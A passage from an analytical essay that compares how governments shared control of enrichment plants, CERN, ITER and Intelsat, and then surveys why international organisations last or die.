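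Sealing the machines also does little to stop a customer from using them to make bomb material. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. A plant that starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste needs about 193 units to make 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent. About three-quarters of that work, or 147 units, goes into reaching 4.5 per cent, the level for reactor fuel. A customer could do the rest by rearranging the pipes between sealed machines or by feeding the product through them again.

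Inspectors therefore need to see the pipes, but companies that have just sealed their machines do not want visitors in the halls. In 1983, six countries with centrifuge programmes or plans, together with Euratom and the IAEA, agreed on a compromise. Inspectors can enter the halls within two hours of asking, a limited number of times a year, and follow agreed routes that let them check the pipes without learning how the centrifuges work.

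## Why has CERN lasted, and why has ITER been harder to run?

Twelve European states set up CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. Its founders chose a subject that nobody needed to keep secret, unlike the technology that the governments behind Urenco shared but had to hide from their customers. CERN has grown ever since. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, also has a peaceful purpose and publishes its results, but it is many years late and will cost several times its original price.

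### What CERN's rules prevent

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Members therefore cannot use it to develop weapons, and they need not fear that others are secretly learning more from it than they are. The same rules made it easier for neutral Switzerland to host the laboratory and for communist Yugoslavia to join. A member can still withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

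Each member has one vote on the Council, CERN's governing body, however much it pays. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so one government can't hold up the laboratory's work. Approving a new programme, or appointing or dismissing the director, takes two-thirds of all members, which prevents a narrow majority from committing the rest to something expensive. Only admitting new members and amending the Convention require unanimity.

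CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, on a scale that the Council resets every three years, so they don't have to argue every year about who benefits most. The original convention (UK Foreign Office, 1960) also limited any one member to 25 per cent of the cost of the basic programme, so that the laboratory would not depend on a single government's money. A member that owes more than two years' contributions loses its vote, which prevents a government from withholding money while still influencing the organisation's decisions.

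A member may also stay out of an additional programme, paying nothing towards it and normally having no vote on it. Without this rule, a government that disliked a new machine would have had to pay for it or try to stop it.

CERN's 1953 convention provided for one laboratory, at Geneva, under one director, and barred the director and staff from taking instructions from any government. Member states therefore could not divide the accelerator among their own industries and laboratories, or manage their nationals at CERN from home.

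### The fusion study group of 1958

In 1958 CERN's managers considered taking on fusion research as a second subject. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in a hydrogen bomb, and physicists hoped to make it happen slowly enough to run a power station. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had worked on it in secret and were about to publish much of their research. *Fusion Divided* (2024) uses archives to reconstruct what happened when CERN proposed a joint study with Euratom.

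CERN's motive was partly to keep its staff. Its main accelerator was due to start up in about two years, and John Adams, the British accelerator expert building it, worried that his best people would then leave. Euratom had money and wanted links with CERN. The plan was to survey the field and recommend whether national centres or a new European one should do the research.

At the Council meeting on 20 June, the states outside Euratom, which held seven of the twelve seats, blocked the proposal. France and Italy were behind in fusion and wanted to collaborate, while Britain was ahead and had the most to lose by sharing. H. L. Verry, who advised on CERN's finances, admitted privately that others might see the British position as "sabotage of the French and Italians interest". A week later the Council approved a much weaker version, in which a CERN group would review the field but do no research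 and issue no binding recommendations. Euratom could only send observers.

The group met three times by March 1959 and did not recommend a joint laboratory. CERN's managers then decided to stay out of fusion, which had commercial and strategic value, and the Council lost interest that December. Adams kept the meetings going as an informal network until 1964, by which time about 250 people had attended. He also became the first director of Britain's new fusion laboratory at Culham.

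Britain's opposition makes sense because it could work with the United States instead. On 3 July 1958, six days after the Council's compromise, the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, and Britain had little reason to give its fusion research to Euratom. CERN's rules worked well in particle physics partly because no government had a comparable advantage to protect there. When the subject was fusion, the same governments would not share under the same rules.

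### Money, members and the next machine

The single site came into question in the 1960s, when CERN planned a much larger accelerator and several countries wanted to host it. The Council proposed amending the Convention to allow more than one laboratory, each with its own Director-General. In 1968 Britain declined to help pay for the machine, and the other members could not agree on a location. Adams, by then the project's leader, suggested building it beside the existing laboratory, where the older accelerator could feed particles into it. This was cheaper, Britain rejoined the project, and the Council approved it in February 1971.

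CERN has kept using its older accelerators to feed newer ones. Schopper (2015), who was Director-General in the 1980s, recalls in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* that CERN dug a 27-kilometre tunnel for a collider that needed only 20 to 22 kilometres, so that a later machine could use it. That machine was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which he thinks would have had only a marginal chance of approval without the tunnel. Each new machine makes the site more valuable, which gives members more reason to stay.

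In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave CERN after 50 years as a member. Austria contributed only 2.2 per cent of CERN's budget, but he said that this used up about 70 per cent of what the country could spend on international research bodies. Under the Convention, notice given in 2009 would have taken effect at the end of 2010, and the other members would have had to pay about 2 per cent more each. The Austrian chancellor overruled him within two weeks, after protests from physicists. CERN could have absorbed the loss of a small member. A large one would have been harder to replace, but the notice period would at least have given the others time to plan.

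Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and its scientists took part under a cooperation agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's Council decided not to renew the agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. Some members criticised CERN for keeping a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow.

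CERN's next test is the Future Circular Collider, a ring about 90 kilometres around. On 22 May 2026 the Council chose its first stage, which would collide electrons with positrons, as the preferred successor to the LHC. The vote was unanimous but did not provide the funding. CERN (2026) aims for a decision by 2028 on whether to build it. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at about €16 billion. *Regrouping for success* (Fountas 2026), by the Council's president, lists €3 billion in the European Commission's draft budget and €860 million in private pledges. Together these would cover about 24 per cent of the cost if the €3 billion stays in the final budget. Some members have asked for an analysis of the options to satisfy their finance ministries.

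In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, the physicist Canelli (2026) considers approval of the accelerator far from guaranteed. She recalls the gloom at an American laboratory after Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. Congress could end that project on its own. At CERN, a two-thirds vote and contributions fixed by formula make sudden cancellation less likely once a machine is approved, but they also slow its approval.

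### Seven members and a reactor in pieces

Seven members signed the ITER agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006: Euratom, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Euratom, the host, acts for its European members and pays five-elevenths of the construction cost, about 45 per cent. Each of the others pays one-eleventh, about 9 per cent.

ITER's members make most of their contributions as finished parts. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) gives each member a "Domestic Agency", which places contracts with that member's industry and delivers the parts to the site. Every partner wanted experience building components for what could become a lucrative industry (Science, 2014).

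ITER's Council must be unanimous to appoint or replace the Director-General, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a member. On most other matters the members must seek consensus, but if they fail they can vote, with weights that reflect their contributions. If the weights matched the cost shares exactly and a simple majority were enough, Europe and any one other member could together outvote the rest.

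Europe cannot withdraw from ITER. Any other member may leave once the agreement has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its full share of the construction cost. If it leaves while the reactor is running, it must also pay its share of dismantling it. The United States had left the project during the design stage in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, which probably made the other governments want a penalty for leaving.

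### How parts became delays

Members get credit for each part at a value fixed in advance and pay any cost above it. A member's agency therefore has reason to resist a design change, because it must pay for the change without getting more credit. The arrangement also hides the total cost. ITER had been expected to cost €5 billion, but by early 2014 it had no official price, according to Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*. The American government estimated its share at $4.0 billion to $6.5 billion. If the other members' costs had been as high in proportion to their shares, the whole reactor would have cost $44 billion to $72 billion.

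Late parts create a similar problem. E&E News' *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on* reports that each day spent waiting for a decision costs the project more than $1 million. Suppose a South Korean part is 100 days late, the project loses $100 million, and the members split that loss by their shares. South Korea then bears about $9 million. If speeding up the factory would have cost it $20 million, South Korea saves money by being late, but the members together lose $80 million more than if it had delivered on time. Europe would bear about $45 million of the same loss, so it would have reason to hurry. The agreement sets no penalty for late delivery.

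The agreement requires an independent review of ITER's management every two years. The 2013 reviewers, led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project "could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. By then the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, Science reported. Six countries were making the superconducting cable for the magnets, and South Korea and Europe were each making part of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the burning fuel.

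Madia's review also found that the Council made decisions only by unanimity, although the agreement allowed it to vote on many of them. When agencies disagreed with the central management, they sometimes bypassed it and lobbied through their governments' delegates on the Council. Senior posts had to reflect the division of funding, which led to too many managers. In June 2013, a dispute over the design of the reactor's foundations stopped work on them for eight months. Director-General Motojima (2013) reported that ITER had met only about 52 per cent of the milestones planned for the previous year.

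In February 2014 the Council approved reforms in response to all the recommendations, according to ITER (2014). Bernard Bigot replaced Motojima in March 2015 and set up an executive board where he and the agency heads could settle problems together. In *Pull together for fusion*, Bigot wrote that it was too late to reverse some earlier choices, including how to make the vacuum vessel. Its two makers had worked to different tolerances, which he estimated had wasted tens of millions of euros. A joint team would have to deal with the mismatch during assembly.

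### The schedule of 2024

The reforms did not make the schedule reliable. In 2016 a review panel found it feasible to start the reactor in 2025, but thought the members were unlikely to provide the extra €4.6 billion needed, according to Science's *Panel backs ITER fusion project’s new schedule, but balks at cost* (2016). Engineers later found that the edges of some vacuum vessel sectors did not match well enough to weld, and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up assembly.

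In July 2024 Bigot's successor, Pietro Barabaschi, presented a new plan that added about €5 billion to the cost:

| Stage | Earlier plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Running on deuterium and tritium, the intended fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year slip in the first row overstates the delay because it compares a brief low-power test, planned for 2025, with the start of real research, planned for 2034. The main experiment has been delayed by four years.

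Assembly has gone better since. Workers installed the sixth of nine vacuum vessel modules in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side, and should install the last two by the second quarter of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Being ahead of schedule is modest evidence of recovery, because the schedule was only two years old and managers who have just announced a long delay tend to leave room for error. The cost is still rising. The European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's contribution had grown by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026).

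The new dates also conflict with the treaty. The agreement took effect in October 2007 for 35 years and reserves the last five for shutting the reactor down, unless France agrees to a shorter period. Shutdown would therefore begin in 2037, two years before the reactor is due to run on its intended fuel. The Council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but it must decide at least six years before expiry, by October 2036. The vote must be unanimous, so each of the seven members will have a veto over the experiment they built the reactor for.

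### Money, directors, exit and knowledge

| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly cash, by national income; the laboratory places the contracts | Mostly parts, by fixed shares; seven agencies place the contracts |
| Director | Two-thirds of members can appoint or dismiss | Only a unanimous Council can appoint or replace |
| Leaving | Open since 1961, at the end of the year after notice | Open since 2017 except to Europe; construction share still due |
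| Expulsion | Two-thirds vote, if a member fails its obligations | No provision |
| Knowledge | Open publication | Publication after time to protect inventions; free licences for public fusion research |

CERN's director controls the budget and can change a supplier. ITER's director must persuade the member's agency that supplies the part, which answers to its own government, and any one of those governments can veto the appointment of his successor. Projects can still succeed when members contribute parts instead of money. Universities in dozens of countries built the LHC's detectors largely this way, but their physicists wanted to use the finished detectors, whereas ITER's agencies also had to satisfy industries that wanted the contracts.

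ITER's stricter exit rules have kept its membership together, but they have also kept in members that others would like to remove. In July 2022 Ambrose quoted a White House spokesperson as saying that the project had "no provision for expulsion of a member state". The EU's energy commissioner gave members of the European Parliament a similar answer in 2025, according to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*. Russia was still taking part in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). Expelling it would mean amending the agreement, which Russia could block. The project also needed Russian parts, and Russia shipped one of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets months after its invasion of Ukraine.

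ITER's members must give one another free licences for public fusion research, but a company cannot learn to weld a vacuum vessel from a licence. Each member learns most from the parts it makes itself, so governments fought over the contracts.

The history of CERN and ITER is poor evidence about shared custody under threat, because neither organisation guards a weapon. ITER will use tritium, which weapon designers also use, but no government would need the reactor in a war, and an enemy would gain little by seizing it.

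### Is fusion simply harder?

ITER may be late mainly because nobody has built anything like it. Some of its bad welds would have happened under any voting rules. CERN's engineers have usually built larger versions of machines they already understood, but an electrical fault still wrecked part of the LHC nine days after it started in 2008 and stopped it for over a year. Fusion projects run by one country have also gone badly. Wendelstein 7-X, a German experiment with unusually twisted magnets, started about a decade late at roughly twice its planned cost.

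Bigot gave a different reason why his job was harder than running CERN. He told Physics Today, in *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, that CERN's members were all European and followed the same standards, while ITER had to agree on standards with suppliers in South Korea, India and China. Culture and distance explain part of this difficulty, but the members made it worse by splitting single components between countries.

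The Joint European Torus at Culham was also a fusion reactor backed by several governments, but it had one site, one director and mostly common funds, and its builders finished it in 1983, after about five years. ITER's plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, will be roughly ten times larger, so the comparison can't show how quickly a better-run ITER could have been built. But it suggests that joint ownership was not ITER's main problem.

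ITER's difficult engineering and its division of the work probably made each other worse. A hard design needs frequent changes, and each change could require negotiation among the agencies that had to pay for it. CERN's way of buying parts would have made those changes easier, but it would also have removed much of the reason for India, South Korea or the United States to join, because they were paying partly to learn how to make the parts.

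## How did Intelsat divide control of a commercially valuable system?

Intelsat, the satellite network that the United States and its allies set up in 1964, sold telephone circuits and paid its owners a return, whereas ITER's members are paying for a reactor that will never earn them money. Intelsat's members therefore had to agree on who would run a profitable business that the United States could have built alone.

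### A lead worth sharing

Despite Sputnik, the United States was ahead in communications satellites. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. In May he promised Congress a global satellite system in the same speech that proposed the moon landing. According to Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), no ally had pressed him to share the system, and his officials had not consulted any.

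AT&T, which carried almost all of America's international calls, told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own global satellite system. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so its network would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. Such a network suited the busy route between the United States and Europe but offered little to poorer countries, where Kennedy's officials wanted to outdo the Soviet Union. The Pentagon also preferred geosynchronous satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

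The United States could not have imposed a global network. An international body, in which each country had one vote, allotted the radio frequencies, and every country on the network had to build a ground station or let someone else build one. Kenny Grosselin concludes in the Space Force Journal that the United States put collaboration with other countries, especially newly independent ones, ahead of short-term profit.

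In August 1962 Congress passed the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which committed the United States to building the system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries". The act also created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a for-profit company, to represent the United States. Telephone companies and other carriers elected six of its 15 directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three. No carrier could vote for more than three directors, which kept AT&T from controlling the board.

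American officials knew that their advantage was temporary. In the State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for talks in Rome that February, they judged that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while no other Western country had the rockets or the satellite technology. They expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage a temporary one.

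The Europeans considered setting up a rival system but lacked the technology, which weakened their bargaining position. They improved it by negotiating as a bloc, although COMSAT wanted to deal with each government separately. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Washington had also approached the Soviet Union, which sent a delegation to Geneva in June 1964. The delegation objected to basing control on telephone traffic and ignoring television, and the Soviet Union did not join.

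### Sixty-one votes

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), opened for signature on 20 August 1964, gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs and the satellites and its votes on the governing committee. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which increased the American share.

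The United States had 61.0 votes out of 100. The European members had 30.5, of which Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Italy 2.2, Switzerland 2.0, and ten smaller members 5.7 combined. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, for a total of 8.5.

If the committee could not agree unanimously, it decided ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could win alone. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and charges, required 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States therefore needed 73.5 votes. With Canada, Australia and Japan it had 69.5, and Britain, France or West Germany could each supply the missing four, as could Italy and Switzerland together. The Europeans could then block a major decision only if Britain, France and West Germany all refused to support it.

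If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5, but only for four of the 14 kinds of decision, and only for the first satellites and the initial global network. The Americans then needed 69.5 votes, exactly what they and their three non-European partners had. Europe could therefore delay the first system for two months but could not stop it unless one of those partners withheld its support. Without Japan's support, for example, the Americans would have needed two votes from Europe.

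New members could join, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion, but newcomers could not take more than 17 votes between them. The American share, which the treaty set at 61.0 per cent, could therefore never fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent and the minimum as 50.5, but 60.1 × 0.83 is 49.9, which is below both a majority and Forethought's own minimum.

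| | Votes in August 1964 | Votes if newcomers took all 17 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Needed for a major decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Needed after 60 days, where the lower margin applied | 69.5 | 59.1 |

Newcomers weakened Europe more than they weakened the United States. As soon as one joined, the three non-European partners had fewer than 8.5 votes, so the Americans needed another member's support even after the delay. But that support could now come from outside Europe. Once newcomers from outside Europe had about 4.4 votes, they and the three partners could supply the full 12.5, and a united Europe could no longer block anything. Countries such as India and Brazil therefore gave Washington useful votes as well as good publicity.

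The United States always had more than half the votes, so the other members could not outvote it. They could veto major decisions only when enough of them acted together. In practice the committee decided most questions unanimously, though each member knew how a vote would go.

### The manager's advantages

COMSAT also managed the system. It proposed the budgets, recommended the types of satellite, invited bids and operated the network. The committee set general policy and had to approve any contract above $500,000. Each country owned or arranged its own ground stations, though they needed the committee's approval to use the satellites. The members owned the satellites jointly, but COMSAT had effective custody of them because it ran the equipment that tracked and commanded them.

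Unlike ITER, Intelsat awarded contracts on price and quality. It was to divide them among members in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. This kept costs down, but American companies had a long head start. By the early 1970s the United States provided about 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat spent 92 per cent of its money there. European governments saw that their contributions were helping American competitors gain experience.

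Members got free use, within the Intelsat system, of inventions and data from the contracts they had jointly funded. One important exception was anything to do with rockets and launching, so the United States shared a good deal about satellites but kept launch technology to itself.

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, and by July 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before the interim agreement existed, so that satellite owed little to the sharing arrangement. The agreement gave COMSAT foreign capital, partners with ground stations, and customers.

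### The Pentagon's separate satellites

In October 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, suspended a military satellite project while the Pentagon explored renting capacity from COMSAT. One plan would have reserved about half of a 24-satellite commercial system for the American government. According to State Department records, European governments told American officials in March 1964 that this was a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join a system that was half military.

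Representative Holifield, who had led the inspection of nuclear sites in 1960, also opposed the plan. He wrote to President Johnson in May that the government should not tie its most sensitive communications to a company that had to pay dividends. General James O'Connell, Johnson's telecommunications adviser, warned that the arrangement would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The talks with COMSAT broke off that summer, and the Air Force went back to building its own satellites. The Space Review attributes the failure mainly to military needs that commercial suppliers could not meet, particularly secure communications.

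The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965), as revised in 1967, committed the US government to using commercial circuits for its general needs and separate military satellites for "unique and vital" ones. It also encouraged selected allies to use the American military system, normally at their own expense, instead of building their own. Britain and NATO nevertheless had their own military satellites by 1970, built by American companies and launched on American rockets.

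The separation made Intelsat much easier to share. A neutral country could join without supporting the American armed forces, and the United States did not need other members' votes to communicate in a war. Intelsat shows that commercial rivals can share control of a technology that also has military uses, but only after the most powerful member has secured a separate supply for its military.

### The terms of 1973

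The interim agreement required the members to negotiate permanent terms that would give every member a part in setting policy. It set a target date of January 1970 but no expiry date, so the old terms would continue until new ones took effect. The United States could therefore have stalled. It could also have blocked the new agreement, which needed approval from two-thirds of the members, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The other members together held less than two-thirds of the quotas.

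The talks lasted 27 months, from February 1969 to May 1971. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, with these main changes:

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 at first, never below 50.6 | No more than 40 per cent on the board, whatever the United States' use |
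| General assembly of governments | None | One vote for each country |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT under contract until 1979, then the organisation's own staff |
| Separate systems | Contrary to the aim of a single system | Allowed after a review |

With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still stop the board from reaching the two-thirds majority it normally needed for important decisions. But the board could also act if all but three of its members agreed, however many votes those three had, so the United States now needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

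In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), the chief American negotiator explained that COMSAT accepted the changes because its managers saw more and more countries building ground stations and joining, and thought Intelsat had to become more international. Membership grew from 69 to 79 during the talks alone. Washburn was defending his own settlement, but its terms support his account. COMSAT kept most of its management role for six more years, and after 1979 Intelsat was to contract out as much work as practicable. By giving up power in stages, Washington lost less than it would have in a quarrel with the 78 other members.

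The United States also still controlled the launches. Under the 1967 policy, it could refuse to launch a foreign communications satellite, or to supply the technology for one, if the satellite would undermine the single global system. An official memorandum in the National Archives warned that if the United States launched a domestic Canadian satellite wholly independent of Intelsat, it could hardly deny the Europeans the same help for a regional one.

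Under Article XIV of the new agreement, an assembly of the member governments would judge whether a proposed regional system would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". Its findings were only recommendations, and a country that ignored them faced no penalty. But U. Alexis Johnson wrote to COMSAT's president early in 1971, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, that the United States would commit itself to launching a European system only if two-thirds of the assembly approved it. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if the United States was opposed. The United States had given up a formal veto over regional systems but could still get much the same result by refusing to launch them.

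The launch policy encouraged European governments to stop depending on American rockets. France and West Germany launched their experimental satellite, Symphonie, on an American rocket in 1974, but only after agreeing not to run it commercially. European ministers had already approved their own rocket, Ariane, in July 1973, and it first flew in 1979. Historians disagree about how much the American restrictions mattered, since France wanted an independent launcher anyway, but the restrictions did strengthen the French argument.

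### Competition, privatisation and sale

Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and American companies followed in 1974. Eutelsat, a European regional system, launched its first satellite in 1983. That year American companies applied to compete with Intelsat on international routes, and in November 1984 President Reagan decided that separate systems were in the national interest. The 1962 Act had allowed for this. Washburn, who had helped to negotiate Article XIV, pointed out that because it set no penalty, his own government could now ignore an adverse finding by the other members, in effect "thumbing its nose" at nearly every other country.

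The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988 and took much of the telephone traffic that Intelsat had relied on. Intelsat had to charge every country the same rates, so when competition on the busy routes forced prices down, poorer countries paid less too. Richer countries now had other suppliers and saw less reason to own the organisation. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the United States' original motive for supporting it.

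In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new Dutch competitor, New Skies, and in 2000 the US Congress passed a law to promote Intelsat's privatisation. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that it kept serving all countries, but governments no longer ran the satellites. Private-equity investors bought the company in 2005. Heavily in debt, it filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020, and in July 2025 a Luxembourg rival, SES, bought it for about $3.1 billion.

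### Did Intelsat meet its aims?

Hadshar and MacAskill think early Intelsat broadly succeeded. It achieved global coverage within five years of its founding and had a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. Intersputnik, the Soviet rival founded in 1971, stayed tiny. They also credit Intelsat with spreading American influence in developing countries. This claim is the weakest, because American films, broadcasts and companies reached those countries in many other ways.

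The eight aims that American officials listed in 1964 are a stricter test of Intelsat's success. Intelsat got a system working quickly, extended it to poorer countries and displayed American leadership. Foreign companies could compete for its contracts but won few in the early years. The single global system that officials had wanted for economic, political and technical reasons lasted less than 20 years, and the United States itself helped to end it.

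Intelsat lasted 28 years under the terms agreed in 1971, with more than 100 members, and for most of that time no single country controlled the technology. The United States accepted the 40 per cent limit in those terms eight years before Ariane flew, when it could still have refused. The timing of other events partly supports the view that the arrangement worked only while one country held the technology. The allies accepted 61 American votes when they had no rockets and demanded better terms as they gained experience, and Europe's own satellites appeared soon after Ariane did.

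The American lead therefore explains the terms of 1964 and the single system better than it explains why Intelsat survived. Countries stayed after the lead had gone because Intelsat sold a useful service at a fair price. Its member governments gave up control once other companies could do the same. They lost little by doing so, since anyone who disliked the new owners could buy circuits from someone else.

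## What did the arrangements that lasted have in common?

Governments ran Intelsat for 37 years, until their telephone companies could buy the same service elsewhere. Britain's veto over American use of the bomb lasted less than five years, and the Multilateral Force never got its ships. The table compares these three with nine other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Dates | Who held the asset | Who could block its use | What partners received | How a member could leave | Outcome |
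|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec consent clause | 1943–48 | United States | Britain, on paper | A say over the bomb | By joint agreement | Britain gave it up |
| Baruch Plan | Proposed 1946 | An international authority | The authority; no state could veto penalties | Licensed nuclear work; later, American disarmament | Never settled | Never began |
| Thor and Jupiter missiles | 1958–63 | Americans held the warheads, hosts operated the missiles | Either side, with its key | Missiles within range of the Soviet Union | By ending the agreement | Withdrawn |
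| NATO bombs for allied aircraft | Late 1950s on | United States | United States; hosts could ground their own aircraft | Protection and a nuclear role | By giving up the role | Continues |
| Multilateral Force | Proposed 1960–65 | All members jointly | Every member | Part-ownership and a place in the crews | Never settled | Never began |
| Nuclear Planning Group | 1966 on | Each nuclear member kept its own weapons | Only the weapons' owner | A hearing and a hand in writing policy | By staying away, as France does | Continues |
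| British Polaris and Trident | 1963 on | Britain | Britain | Missiles, parts and data | Either side could refuse new supplies | Continues |
| Euratom ownership | 1957 on | Plant operators | The Commission, if an operator broke the rules | Shared supply rules and inspection | By leaving Euratom, as Britain did | Continues |
| Urenco | 1970 on | A joint company | Each of three governments, on exports | Enriched uranium without American supply | A sale needed the other governments' agreement | Continues |
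| CERN | 1954 on | The laboratory | Just over a third of members, on new programmes | Accelerators | At the end of the year after notice | Continues |
| ITER | 2006 on | The central organisation, once parts arrived | Every member, on the total budget | Manufacturing experience and research | After ten years, except Europe; construction share still due | Under construction |
| Intelsat | 1964–2001 | COMSAT, later Intelsat's own staff | The United States at first, later only groups of members | Circuits and a return on investment | On notice | Privatised |

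Seven of the twelve lasted more than 20 years. Two ended within six years, two never began, and ITER is too young to judge.

### How often international bodies die

International organisations close more often than many scholars have assumed. Those scholars reasoned that organisations would last because they are costly to set up and members adapt to them. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) finds that, of 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2006, 216 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2016. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a similar count from another dataset, 200 out of 534. Prominent organisations have lasted better, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths among them since 1815.

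Deaths of organisations cluster around wars, depressions and sudden shifts in power. Between 1939 and 1949, 19 of 64 organisations died, compared with 16 of 177 between 1968 and 1978. In the earlier period, 55 per cent of organisations less than ten years old died. The rate was 38 per cent for those dealing with matters such as security or trade, and 16 per cent for technical ones, which handled things like postal services and standards. Of organisations with fewer than ten members, 40 per cent died, against 15 per cent of those with more than 20.

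A shock can end one institution and leave a similar one intact, as happened with the commissions that kept the Danube and the Rhine open to shipping. Both had survived the First World War. Germany declared the Danube commission dissolved in 1940, and after the war the Soviet Union, which controlled most of the countries along the river, refused to restore it on Western terms. The Rhine remained under Western control, and its commission still operates.

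On these figures, CERN had good prospects because it was technical and had 12 founding members. NATO did not, because security organisations were more than twice as likely to die as technical ones. But the sample covers only bodies with a charter, a permanent staff and at least three member states, so it leaves out the two-party deals over the Quebec clause, Thor and Polaris. It also covers only organisations that were actually created, so it doesn't count the Baruch Plan or the Multilateral Force as failures.

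### Six explanations

The American bombs kept in Europe for NATO are the best evidence that an arrangement lasts when one party keeps physical possession. Americans have guarded them since the 1950s, so presidents have had less reason to fear that an ally would use them alone. Britain's missiles are evidence against this explanation, because the United States supplies them but Britain carries them on its own submarines, and that arrangement has lasted over 60 years. Possession also protects only the party that has it. The United States had sole possession of the bomb in the 1940s, and Britain lost its veto over the bomb's use.

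A second explanation is that partners stay because they get something they could not get alone, but the arrangement has to benefit everyone whose consent it needs, including the strongest party. None of CERN's founders could afford its accelerators alone. The Multilateral Force offered West Germany a share in a nuclear fleet that it could not have had otherwise, but the plan failed because most of the other governments saw little in it for themselves. Similarly, by 1947 the Quebec clause gave the Americans, the stronger party, nothing they wanted.

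CERN also supports the idea that a narrow scope helps, because its ban on military work kept out the disputes most likely to divide its members. But the Quebec clause, a single promise about a single weapon, was narrower still and did not last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted the policy areas each organisation covered and found no consistent advantage for either narrow or broad scope. A broad remit can even save an organisation. Governments founded the Bank for International Settlements in 1930 mainly to handle German war reparations, and it lost that job in 1932. It survived because its statutes also gave it the task of helping central banks cooperate. A subject with low political stakes seems to help, whether the remit is narrow or broad.

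A common enemy gives allies a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't determine how much power the strongest ally will share. The Soviet threat held NATO together during the Cold War, and the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an American-led alliance against communism, dissolved in the 1970s after the United States and China improved their relations. But NATO's nuclear sharing outlived the Soviet Union, though with far fewer bombs, and the Quebec clause ended just as the Soviet threat was growing.

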